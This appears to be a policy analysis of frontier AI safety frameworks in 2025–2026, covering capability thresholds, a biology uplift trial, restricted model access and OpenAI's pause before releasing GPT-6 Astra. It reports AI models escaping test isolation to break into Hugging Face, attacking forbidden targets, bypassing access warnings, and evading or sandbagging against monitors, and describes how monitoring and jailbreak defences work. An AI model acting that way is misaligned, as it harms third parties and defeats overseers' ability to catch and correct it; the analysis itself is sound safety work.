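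### Google DeepMind's alerts

Google DeepMind used a different threshold. In 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached its alert threshold for cyberattacks, and that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, had reached its alert threshold for CBRN weapons. It did not conclude that either model had reached a Critical Capability Level. After the cyberattack alert, the company planned to test more often and speed up its work on safeguards. In November 2025, it found that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached a Critical Capability Level.

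Google DeepMind used these alerts to prepare for later models, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic acted as if their current models had already crossed a threshold. Google DeepMind's approach avoids restricting models too early, but it works only if the company can still tell a model near the threshold from one past it. Anthropic had found with Opus 4 that telling them apart takes longer as a model gets closer to the threshold.

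### A trial in a real laboratory

The biology thresholds concern what people with basic training could do with AI's help, which a written test measures only indirectly. Three weeks after ASL-3 was activated, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) examined whether the companies' tests measured the risk they were meant to measure. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) then tested the effect of AI assistance on novices in a laboratory.

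The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and randomly divided them into two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The models included Claude Opus 4, so the trial is directly relevant to the decision to activate ASL-3. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals and a fully equipped laboratory, but no instructions on how to do the work.

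Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. AI seemed most helpful for growing human cells, where 69% succeeded with it and 55% without it, though this could be chance. It was weakest at assembling DNA, because the models often suggested incorrect sequences and materials. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because people learn manual skills better by watching someone.

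The result is evidence against a very large effect, but the models may still have helped. So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues combined data from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

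A real attacker might do worse than these participants, because the researchers provided the equipment and materials, simplified some tasks and did not ask anyone to carry out the whole process. But an attacker might also do better, because many participants made limited use of the AI. Of those who had it, 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model identify what has gone wrong. The models of 2026 are also considerably more capable than those tested. For these reasons, Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

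AI helped much more with work done at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The two studies suggest that by mid-2025 AI could supply much of an expert's knowledge but much less of the manual skill. Anthropic had graded written plans in its trial, so the trial probably overstated how much Opus 4 would help someone in a laboratory.

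Almost 90% of participants in Zhang and colleagues' study reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. Few of them had used Opus 4, so the finding mostly concerns models without ASL-3 protections. It suggests that a company whose model had really reached the threshold could not have relied on its ordinary safeguards.

### What the trial shows about caution

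Anthropic and OpenAI may have acted earlier than they needed to, but they could not have known this at the time. Anthropic activated ASL-3 a month before the trial began and nine months before its results appeared. The researcher writing for METR reports that the study cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and that four new frontier models came out while it was running. A company that waited for this kind of evidence would get results only for models it had already replaced.

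The researcher proposes running large trials about twice a year, alongside quicker tests for each new model. If a trial found more danger than expected, the company would tighten its safeguards. This plan could work for a model that people reach through the company's service, but not for one whose weights anyone can download. It also requires companies to have the safeguards ready before a trial shows they are needed.

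Expert opinion was not a reliable substitute for the trial. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result. The median forecast was that 27% of the participants with AI would complete the core tasks, about five times the actual figure. Virologists did worst, with a median of 40%. Superforecasters, who have a strong record of accurate predictions, expected 16%. Forecasters had underestimated AI's scores on hacking tests for the end of 2025, but here they overestimated what people would achieve with its help. If the companies' advisers made the same mistake, they would have encouraged premature designations.

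The forecasters still saw a danger after learning the result. Their median estimate of the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said they would raise it to 0.7% if a later trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. For an outbreak with 100,000 deaths, an increase from 0.3% to 0.7% adds 400 expected deaths. Safeguards that prevented a tenth of that increase would save 40 lives on average. But safeguards also slow some medical research, and nobody has measured how many deaths that causes.

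### Whether a company can be shown wrong

OpenAI predicted that a model would reach its High threshold in biology. A month later, the company treated a model as High, but said only that it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. In 2026, OpenAI was still "treating" GPT-5.5 and the specialized GPT-Rosalind-5.5 as High in biology. The original forecast may well have come true by then, but OpenAI has not said that it did. As the tests become too easy for the models, it gets harder to find a result that would end the designation.

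Public statements can obscure whether a developer has proved that a model has a dangerous ability or is only taking precautions. On the day OpenAI wrote that it lacked definitive evidence about GPT-5.3-Codex, Sam Altman called it "our first model that hits 'high'" for cybersecurity, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's wording was more careful, but one reader in an online discussion of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* still wondered how the company distinguished a model that had reached ASL-3 from one that it merely treated that way.

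The companies did not apply these designations automatically, however. Anthropic did not apply ASL-3 to Claude Sonnet 4, and OpenAI kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High even though it had already forecast that its models would reach that level. The safeguards that follow a designation cost money and annoy customers, so the greater worry is that a company will underrate a dangerous model to avoid them. Outsiders might not discover this for years, because a model can be dangerous for a long time before anyone misuses it.

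The forecasters in Parry and colleagues' study were easy to prove wrong because they had given percentages for a result that others would measure. OpenAI gave no probability or date for either of its warnings. Anthropic said it might remove the ASL-3 protections if Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold, but its announcement did not specify what result would show this. Both companies could specify such a result for a repeat of the laboratory trial, in which the forecasters expect about 7% of novices with 2026 models to succeed. If a company announced in advance the success rate at which it would relax its safeguards, outsiders could check both its forecast and whether it kept its word.

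## Limiting who may use a model

A company that treats a model as dangerous must decide who may use it. Short of full release, it can release the model in stages, give it only to vetted partners, issue two versions with different safeguards, or keep it for its own employees. Each option delays wide access to the model's capabilities only until someone else offers a similar model without the same limits, so the decision to restrict a model depends partly on a forecast of what competitors will do.

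### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of fairly coherent text. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce misleading news, spam and abusive posts, or to impersonate others online. It withheld the full model and published a version with 124 million parameters. It released versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters in May and August, while watching for misuse. It published the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

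OpenAI knew from the start that others could copy its work, and hoped the delay would give researchers time to discuss the risks. It gave them little time, because in August two Brown University researchers, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own version of the full-size model, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz calls GPT-2 harmless in hindsight but thinks the concern was reasonable, because OpenAI did not know what a flood of machine-written text would do.

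OpenAI could not undo any of these steps, because people could keep the weights they had downloaded. Frontier developers now usually run their strongest models on computers they control, so they can watch what the first users do and withdraw access if something goes wrong.

### Project Glasswing

The danger was much more concrete with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic kept from the public because it could find and exploit unknown software flaws. The 24-hour review in February 2026, before employees began using the model widely, was instead about damage it might do to the company's own systems.

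On April 7, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which offered the model to organizations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only. About 40 organizations had access by early May, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* lists Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia and JPMorgan Chase among the reported early testers. The partners were supposed to find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. Anthropic estimated that a competitor would need another six to eighteen months to release a model with similar hacking ability.

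### A restriction the policy did not require

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the company to withhold Mythos Preview from general sale. The policy has no threshold for hacking, and Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophe to be low in the areas the policy does cover. It thought the risk from new biological and chemical weapons would remain low even if it released the model to everyone.

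Mowshowitz finds it alarming that the policy did not cover the danger, especially since Anthropic already knew about the model when it issued the rewritten version in February. He is somewhat reassured that the company held the model back anyway, but concludes that outsiders have to trust Anthropic to show common sense. That seems right, since a framework covers only the dangers its writers chose to list. A company can always be more careful than its framework requires, but Anthropic could have lifted this restriction at any time without breaking a promise, and it has no obligation to restrict its next model in the same way.

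OpenAI's framework would have handled this case better because it covers hacking. In February, OpenAI treated a weaker model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High in that category. Under the same rule, Anthropic would have had to keep Mythos Preview off general sale until it had adequate safeguards, which is close to what Anthropic chose to do. The rule would not have determined which defenders should get the model first.

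### Whether Anthropic exaggerated the danger

Neowin reported that Sam Altman accused Anthropic of using fear to market Mythos. Other skeptics pointed out that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about two weeks after Glasswing began, did about as well on several hacking tests. In one test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 in 2, a difference too small to rank the models.

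Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gathered the public evidence and distinguished vulnerability discovery, which is finding a weakness in software, from exploit development, which is turning a known weakness into a working attack. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into an index that mainly measures exploit development. On this index, the version of Mythos Preview that partners received was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some earlier comparisons had used a weaker snapshot of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and others had used tests on which both models scored near the maximum.

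It is less clear how much better Mythos Preview is at finding flaws. The number of serious flaws on public record across 21 notable organizations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits to the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program whose maintainers had already used other AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks the model helps defenders mostly by raising fewer false alarms and better identifying which flaws matter.

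These findings support Anthropic's decision to restrict the model, because a model that writes working exploits helps attackers a great deal. They give less support to the idea that defenders needed this particular model, since defenders could probably have found many of the flaws by spending more on older models.

### One model in two forms

On June 9, nine weeks after Glasswing began, Anthropic released a new model in two forms. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, while Glasswing partners received Claude Mythos 5, the same model without the safeguards on hacking. Classifiers check Fable 5's traffic for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, in which a competitor collects a model's answers to train its own. When a classifier detects one of these, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Anthropic informs the user.

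With the classifiers on, Fable 5 made no progress on Anthropic's hacking tasks, although these tests did not include attempts to get around the safeguards. Outside researchers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none, but the AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test. In the system card, Anthropic calls breaking the safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". The company also keeps all traffic for 30 days to spot attacks spread over many requests.

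Anthropic accepted many false alarms when it released Fable 5. An executive called the release "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions, which could still mean almost 50,000 in every million. If attackers ran 100 of those million sessions and the classifiers caught them all, over 99% of the affected sessions would still belong to other people. Most of these people lose little, because Opus 4.8, which answers in Fable 5's place, is a capable model. Biologists lose more, because Fable 5 passes most biology questions to it.

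Anthropic planned a separate program for them that removes the safeguards on biology and chemistry but leaves those on hacking in place. This lets a developer fit a model's limits to a user's profession. But all these forms share the same weights, and the classifiers are separate software, so a thief who stole Fable 5's weights would also have Mythos 5. A US government order interrupted access to both forms soon after launch. Anthropic later restored it and used the same split for version 5.1.

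### OpenAI's programs for defenders

OpenAI planned from the start to admit more people. In February 2026 it launched Trusted Access for Cyber. Users who verify their identity with a photo of a government ID face fewer obstacles in security work, according to the programmer Willison (2026). A week after Glasswing began, OpenAI added GPT-5.4-Cyber, which it had trained to refuse fewer requests, and planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them.

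OpenAI has been stricter with its stronger models. In May, it offered GPT-5.5-Cyber only to defenders of critical infrastructure. For GPT-5.6, it planned to reserve the riskiest hacking and biology abilities for vetted organizations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. In August, it introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber and split Daybreak, its wider program for defenders, into two tiers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were struggling with high refusal rates at the time. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) announced that security companies would build the models into their own products and services, so their customers could benefit without joining the program themselves.

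When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it let only a small group of testers use the model for advanced hacking work and planned to give Daybreak Blue, one of the two tiers, the same access next. On the same day, OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidized access, training and technical support for people who protect essential services (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, 2026). A small water company that passes the vetting may still lack the staff or money to use such a model well.

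### Altman's objection to "a chosen few"

In August, while OpenAI was delaying Astra, Altman wrote that it was not a good strategy "to keep powerful models to a chosen few" (quoted in Benzinga's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Says Astra AI Will Be ‘Generally Available’* (2026)). He worries that people will give up too much liberty because they fear losing control of AI, and that a handful of companies will end up in charge. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) interpreted this as a thinly veiled reference to Dario Amodei. In October, Altman told Politico that it would be unacceptable for one San Francisco laboratory to control the technology and hand out its benefits, according to Huxiu's *Sam Altman专访* (2026).

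Revell (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks*, reports that Altman accepts some harm from broad access, including scams and hacks. He does not accept catastrophe, which he thinks society cannot let happen even once. This principle does not settle whether to limit access to Mythos Preview, because hacking can range from stealing a password to attacking a national power grid. OpenAI's framework treats the most serious hacking as a possible cause of severe harm.

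The two companies also differ less in practice than Altman's remarks suggest. Since June, both have offered the public a model with safeguards and given vetted defenders one with fewer. They still disagree about how many defenders should qualify. In mid-August, Mythos 5 was still available only by invitation, while OpenAI had been aiming for thousands of verified users since April. A larger program reaches small teams that a list of famous companies leaves out, but each added user might misuse the model or lose control of an account.

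### How long the head start lasts

Whether a small program or a large one is safer depends heavily on when attackers get a similar model elsewhere. In a hypothetical case, a new model can find 9,000 serious flaws. A small group of partners fixes 300 a week. A large program fixes 600 a week, but its screening stops only 90% of attacks. Once attackers have a similar model, everyone else does too, and defenders fix 600 a week in either case. The table measures the total danger in flaw-weeks. One flaw-week is one unfixed flaw fully exposed to attackers for a week. While the screening still works, each unfixed flaw in the large program adds a tenth of a flaw-week each week.

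| Attackers get a similar model after | Small group of partners | Large program |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 50,700 flaw-weeks | 39,420 flaw-weeks |
| 26 weeks | 1,200 flaw-weeks | 6,750 flaw-weeks |

If attackers are four weeks behind, the small group has fixed just 1,200 flaws when they arrive, and the large program does better. If they are 26 weeks behind, the small group has fixed 7,800, and the harm from attacks that the large program's screening misses outweighs the benefit of its speed. The large program would still do better in this case if its screening stopped more than about 98% of attacks. In reality, new software keeps adding flaws, and users often install fixes late, so defenders need a longer lead than the example implies.

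Anthropic's forecast of six to eighteen months was somewhat too long. OpenAI released Astra just under five months after Glasswing began and reported a perfect score for it on ExploitBench, a test of exploit development. But Astra had safeguards, so its release did not give attackers unrestricted access to the same capabilities. Attackers gain much more from an equally capable model whose weights anyone can download, because they can remove its safeguards.

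Opinions differ on how close such models are. In August, the security blog rud.is (2026) offered the opinion that GLM 5.3, which is free to download, was already as capable as Mythos 5. SiliconANGLE likewise wrote that Chinese developers had matched the best American models. Altman told Politico that OpenAI's best unreleased model was far stronger than anything from a Chinese company. None of these broad comparisons measures hacking skill the way Epoch AI did. If rud.is was right, the restrictions on Mythos 5 were by then mostly hindering defenders.

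Altman opposes licenses for models one or two generations behind the frontier, even if some bad things happen as a result. The harm depends partly on how well defenders have prepared by the time a model falls that far behind, and they may not have long. If each numbered release counts as a generation, GPT-5.5 was two generations behind when Astra appeared, less than five months after GPT-5.5's release. Many organizations take longer than that to replace vulnerable software.

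The objection that restriction concentrates power in "a chosen few" also depends on how long a lead lasts, but a longer lead makes it stronger. If competitors catch up within months, a restriction gives nobody lasting control. If one company stays ahead for years, defenders have plenty of time, but that company and its partners gain an advantage that nobody else can match. A critic who expects rivals to catch up soon therefore has a good case that restriction is futile, but a weaker one that it concentrates power.

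### Model 2

The concern about power applies most directly to models that a company uses only internally. One of these is Model 2, which appeared in Anthropic's August Risk Report and was slightly ahead of Mythos 5. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2. Employees used both Model 2 and Mythos 5 "heavily" for coding, work with agents and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*.

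Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains "many different exploratory versions of models that we don't intend to release" and that Model 2 was one of them, rather than describing the decision as a safety measure. This explanation is plausible, because Model 2 improved on Mythos 5 much less than Mythos Preview improved on Opus 4.6, and preparing a model for customers takes considerable work. Mowshowitz notes that the report also describes a Model 1, roughly equal to Mythos 5, which Anthropic did not expect to use widely even internally.

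Keeping a model internal prevents misuse by customers, but then only Anthropic benefits from the model's work, including the data it generates. Outside defenders gain nothing, and the public learns only what the company chooses to publish about the model. Altman's remark about Chinese competitors shows that OpenAI also has stronger models than the ones it sells.

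## Pausing training and then releasing: the case of GPT-6 Astra

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns for the first time, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). It may also have been the first frontier developer to publicly slow a model because of its hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*. OpenAI warned on August 7 that Astra might have Critical hacking ability, confirmed the rating on September 1 and released the model on September 3, 27 days after the warning. In between, the company held back several kinds of work for different lengths of time and for two separate reasons.

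### A security incident and a warning

In July, OpenAI models taking part in hacking tests with reduced safeguards got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face and four other services. Nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, and Astra was not involved.

The warning about Astra came from a few days of internal tests and expert assessments in early August. In response, OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It also began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent and planned to have government agencies and outside safety organizations test the model. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay.

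OpenAI had begun to slow down before this warning. Earlier the same week, Michael Dalton, a member of its technical staff, told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". OpenAI's explanations of the slowdown vary. On August 18 it told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but on September 1 it wrote that it had paused certain training for two weeks after the incident to strengthen its training systems. The later account is more specific and fits Dalton's remark, so the pause would probably have happened even if Astra had been poor at hacking. This makes the pause weak evidence that OpenAI's forecasts can stop a training run. The warning about Astra mainly led to stricter rules for that model and for other work related to hacking.

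### What stopped and what it waited for

OpenAI paused only part of its work on Astra. It continued the training and testing that already met the new requirements, as well as work on products for customers.

| Work held back | Reason | What it waited for | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Hugging Face incident | A more limited and secure way to run code, then individual checks | Some fairly quickly, others after further changes |
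| RL training of the latest models meant for release, including some training of Astra | Hugging Face incident | Safer research environments and wider monitoring | After two weeks |
| Work with Astra, or related to hacking, that fell short of the new security rules | Warning about Astra | Stronger isolation and other controls | Gradually; much of it was still on hold on August 18 |
| The largest planned RL run, for future versions of Astra | Both | Safeguards that worked and evidence of alignment from smaller runs | August 28 |
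| Some smaller experimental training runs | Not stated | Not stated | Still on hold on September 1 |

The largest run, which attracted much of the attention, was for future versions of Astra, so holding it back did not in itself delay the model that OpenAI released in September.

To meet the security requirements, engineers had to run untrusted code in better-isolated environments and separate riskier work from the internet. They designed the network so that a model that broke into one part would not automatically reach the internet or other internal systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research to the new environments first, so the pause delayed this research less than other work.

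OpenAI also had to monitor more of what its models were doing. It had previously concentrated on internal deployment and frontier RL runs, which it considered the riskiest work. In the new system, small detectors read a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful AI investigators, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. This system accounts for the roughly 20% of extra computing power.

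OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. A dangerous action could therefore continue for about an hour even if everyone followed the procedure, which is a long time for a model that can work much faster than a person.

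OpenAI also delayed its largest RL run to see first, in smaller training runs and tests, how models behaved and whether its safeguards worked. This is a way of forecasting behavior, much as developers use small models to predict a large model's loss, but it has no established formula. OpenAI's announcements don't specify what results the smaller runs had to produce. When it restarted the large run, the company said only that the new safety and security requirements were in place, so outsiders cannot tell how strong the evidence of alignment was.

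### Why OpenAI rated Astra Critical

ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra achieved its perfect score even at the lowest reasoning effort tested. OpenAI suspects this score is too high because Astra may have learned about some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published one and used that instead.

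OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unreported flaws. In a test based on software like that in OpenAI's own systems, Astra broke through 10 of 22 targets, compared with one for Sol. Astra scored only 42.4% on ExploitGym, a broader test of turning known flaws into working attacks, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

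The Critical threshold concerns unknown flaws in real, well-defended systems, so the expert assessments mattered more than the benchmarks. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the target's source code, standard research tools and up to 64 helper agents. They supervised it for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra could take control of a computer through a widely used browser. The experts then noticed that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release. In a separate test on a hardened operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user account to full control in no more than 12 hours.

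Irregular, an outside security laboratory, found a similar improvement. Astra solved 86 of the laboratory's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, and found serious, previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

OpenAI could have used Irregular's results to argue for the lower rating. OpenAI's framework refers to "many" hardened systems, and the system card describes successful attacks by OpenAI's own experts' model on only one browser and one operating system. The company still chose the stricter rating, so in this case it did not use the vagueness of "many" to avoid its own rules.

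OpenAI also rated Astra High in biology and below High in AI self-improvement. Three days after the release, it claimed to have built an AI research intern. That claim is compatible with the lower rating because the High threshold for self-improvement requires more than an intern's help.

### Why OpenAI thought it could release the model

OpenAI had to guard against people using Astra for attacks and against Astra taking harmful actions without being asked. In tests with jailbreak prompts, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed hacking requests, compared with 59% for Sol. This comparison favors Astra somewhat, because OpenAI had generated the prompts to defeat earlier models. However, half of the prompts came from an attacking model that was not used in Astra's training, which makes it less likely that Astra had simply learned to recognize the attacks.

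A refusal rate of 91.5% would not be enough on its own. If an attacker tried ten unrelated jailbreaks and each had an 8.5% chance of success, at least one would work about 59% of the time. OpenAI therefore also uses classifiers to block dangerous answers, refuses more requests from accounts that look risky, and can ban users. The refusal tests did not include these protections. Four private companies that tested the model with its safeguards found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own automated search found new ones, which the company says it addressed before launch.

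Astra's limits also depend on who is using it. Defenders use working demonstrations of attacks to decide which flaws to fix first. In tests of creating these demonstrations, the standard version completed 2.4% of the tasks, while Astra with the access OpenAI gives to vetted defenders completed 92%. OpenAI released a model with Critical abilities to the public but tried to prevent the public from using most of the dangerous ones.

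OpenAI built a test based on the Hugging Face incident to find out whether Astra would cross boundaries by itself. It gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and placed an easier but forbidden target nearby. Without the usual safeguards, Sol attacked the forbidden target in about 55% of attempts at maximum reasoning effort, while Astra never did. In another test, models encountered warnings such as an access-denied message. Sol tried to get around the restriction 64% of the time, and Astra 19%.

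These are large improvements, but they depend heavily on the situation. Astra still took malicious actions in the UK AI Security Institute's simulated hacking challenges, and OpenAI acknowledges that its result of zero covers only two planted targets. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, had three days with Astra and saw little misbehavior. But the model showed signs of suspecting a test in 41% of samples at one high setting and 51% at the maximum. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

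OpenAI also tested whether the safeguards its public products had in July would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, and it believes they would have. This supports the case for release, but it also suggests that the company had stronger safeguards on customers' use of its models than on its own research.

### A model that is harder to monitor

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists a drop in "monitorability" among the most important facts about the launch. Monitorability is how well an observer, usually another AI model, can detect misbehavior from what a model writes and does. Astra often writes less of its reasoning than Sol and is better at controlling what it writes. When researchers told the models to reason in a certain way, such as by avoiding particular words, Astra complied in 60.9% of medium-length cases and Sol in 16.1%.

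The UK institute found a related change in how well the models solve mathematics problems without writing down any reasoning. Sol had a 50% success rate on problems that take people 3.6 minutes, while Astra had the same rate on problems that take people 30.9 minutes, although it may have seen some of them in training. When a model can do more without written reasoning, a monitor has less to read.

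This matters for the Critical rating as well as for release, because tests of dangerous abilities assume that a model is trying to do well. OpenAI instructed Sol and Astra to fail questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that they were doing so. A monitor that read their reasoning caught almost all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concludes that if Astra tried to underperform secretly, the company "would likely be unable to catch it reliably". There is no sign in these tests that Astra underperformed without instructions. However, in another experiment it wrote much less reasoning when researchers mentioned a monitor, without asking it to hide anything.

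Monitors that also see a model's actions do much better. When researchers told Astra to attack the forbidden target, these monitors caught every successful attack, because the actions themselves were incriminating. They are weaker against subtle misbehavior, such as poor work that looks like an honest mistake. OpenAI justified the release by arguing that Astra breaks fewer rules than Sol and that monitoring is only a second line of defense. This argument is reasonable for a single release, but it weakens with each model that is harder to monitor than the last. The company promises not to accept further decline "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to demonstrate alignment, but it does not say where that limit is.

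### Whether the framework worked

The best evidence that the framework worked is that OpenAI paused work on August 7 because it could not rule out a danger, almost four weeks before it confirmed the rating. It also accepted delays to frontier research and published test results that made its own model look worse. Four weeks is less rushed than it sounds, because OpenAI had been strengthening its safeguards against hacking since February, and a company that has prepared well should need only a short pause.

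The main argument that OpenAI did not fully follow its framework is that it paused only some of its work, although its rule for Critical models called for a halt until it had specified a Critical standard. OpenAI could reply that the rule requires it only to specify the safeguards, so the halt could end as soon as it had written them down. In practice, it was stricter in one respect, because it kept work on hold until the new controls were running. But it had not published a Critical standard in advance, so it decided what was needed and judged whether it had done enough within the same few weeks.

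Outside testers had little time to check that judgment. Apollo had three days, and the UK institute had too little time to complete its tests of how easily monitors can follow Astra when it works as an agent. OpenAI's leaders, who did not need the agreement of any outside body, decided that the safeguards were sufficient. They based this decision partly on an internal report that includes details unsuitable for publication.

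Reactions in August focused more on whether a company can restrain itself than on the wording of the framework. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that keeping humans in charge would take "more than a unilateral temporary pause" and that governments should stop the creation of superhuman autonomous systems. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for tools to coordinate the pace of development across laboratories and countries. Forlini thought the new protections were difficult to judge because OpenAI had not yet published a full technical account of the incident. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told her that closely following what agents do was "101 of agent monitoring", which suggests that OpenAI was partly catching up on basic precautions.

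The framework succeeded in making OpenAI treat an uncertain result as serious, but it worked poorly as a rule for stopping because the company decided for itself how much to stop and when to start again. Outsiders cannot tell from the length of the pause, 27 days, whether it was long enough. To judge that, they would have needed a Critical standard that OpenAI had published before it had a model to release.

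### The promised revision and later models

In August, OpenAI promised to rewrite its framework. Most of it dated from 2023, when Critical models were still hypothetical, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI also planned to involve outside organizations, but it had not finished the new rules for training by the end of September.

On November 18 OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI now trains models in environments without an internet connection, and its systems automatically stop the work if they detect that a model has reached the internet. Once someone orders a research workload to stop, the model's output should end within 35 seconds. The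 automatic stop improves on the August procedure because it does not depend on how quickly staff reach a decision. For other kinds of misbehavior, people could still take much longer than 35 seconds to decide.

A company can change a description of its current safeguards more easily than a framework that commits it to act when a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI seems not to have published a third version of its Preparedness Framework by early December 2026. If that is right, the published rule for the next Critical model is still the one that OpenAI applied flexibly to Astra.

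OpenAI treated only part of the GPT-6 family as Critical. On September 22 it added two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, trained with the same types of data and methods as Astra. It rated both High in hacking and biology and gave them the safeguards used for GPT-5.6 instead of the stricter ones developed for Astra. OpenAI did not test Luna separately for Critical ability in biology, because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on every test for the High level. This saves work, but it assumes that a model that does worse on the High tests would not do better on the Critical ones.

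A week later, OpenAI launched "dots", agents that run continuously on Astra, and covered them in an appendix to Astra's system card. Running continuously gives a model more time to act and more chances to make a serious mistake, so a company can increase the risk from a model it has already approved without training a new one.

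## How expectations about rivals change the commitments

Competitors can undo the benefit of restricting a model, and OpenAI and Anthropic both allow for this in their safety frameworks. Each company's commitments can therefore depend on its rivals' models and safeguards, which are often harder to judge than its own because competitors keep their best systems private.

### OpenAI's clause on reckless rivals

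Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also conclude that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly acknowledge the change. It must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support its claim that they are.

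OpenAI can use the clause only after a rival has acted, not merely because it expects one to be reckless. OpenAI must also stay more protective than the rival, but if the rival has no safeguards, OpenAI could drop most of its own and still meet that requirement. The main limit is therefore OpenAI's own judgment about overall risk.

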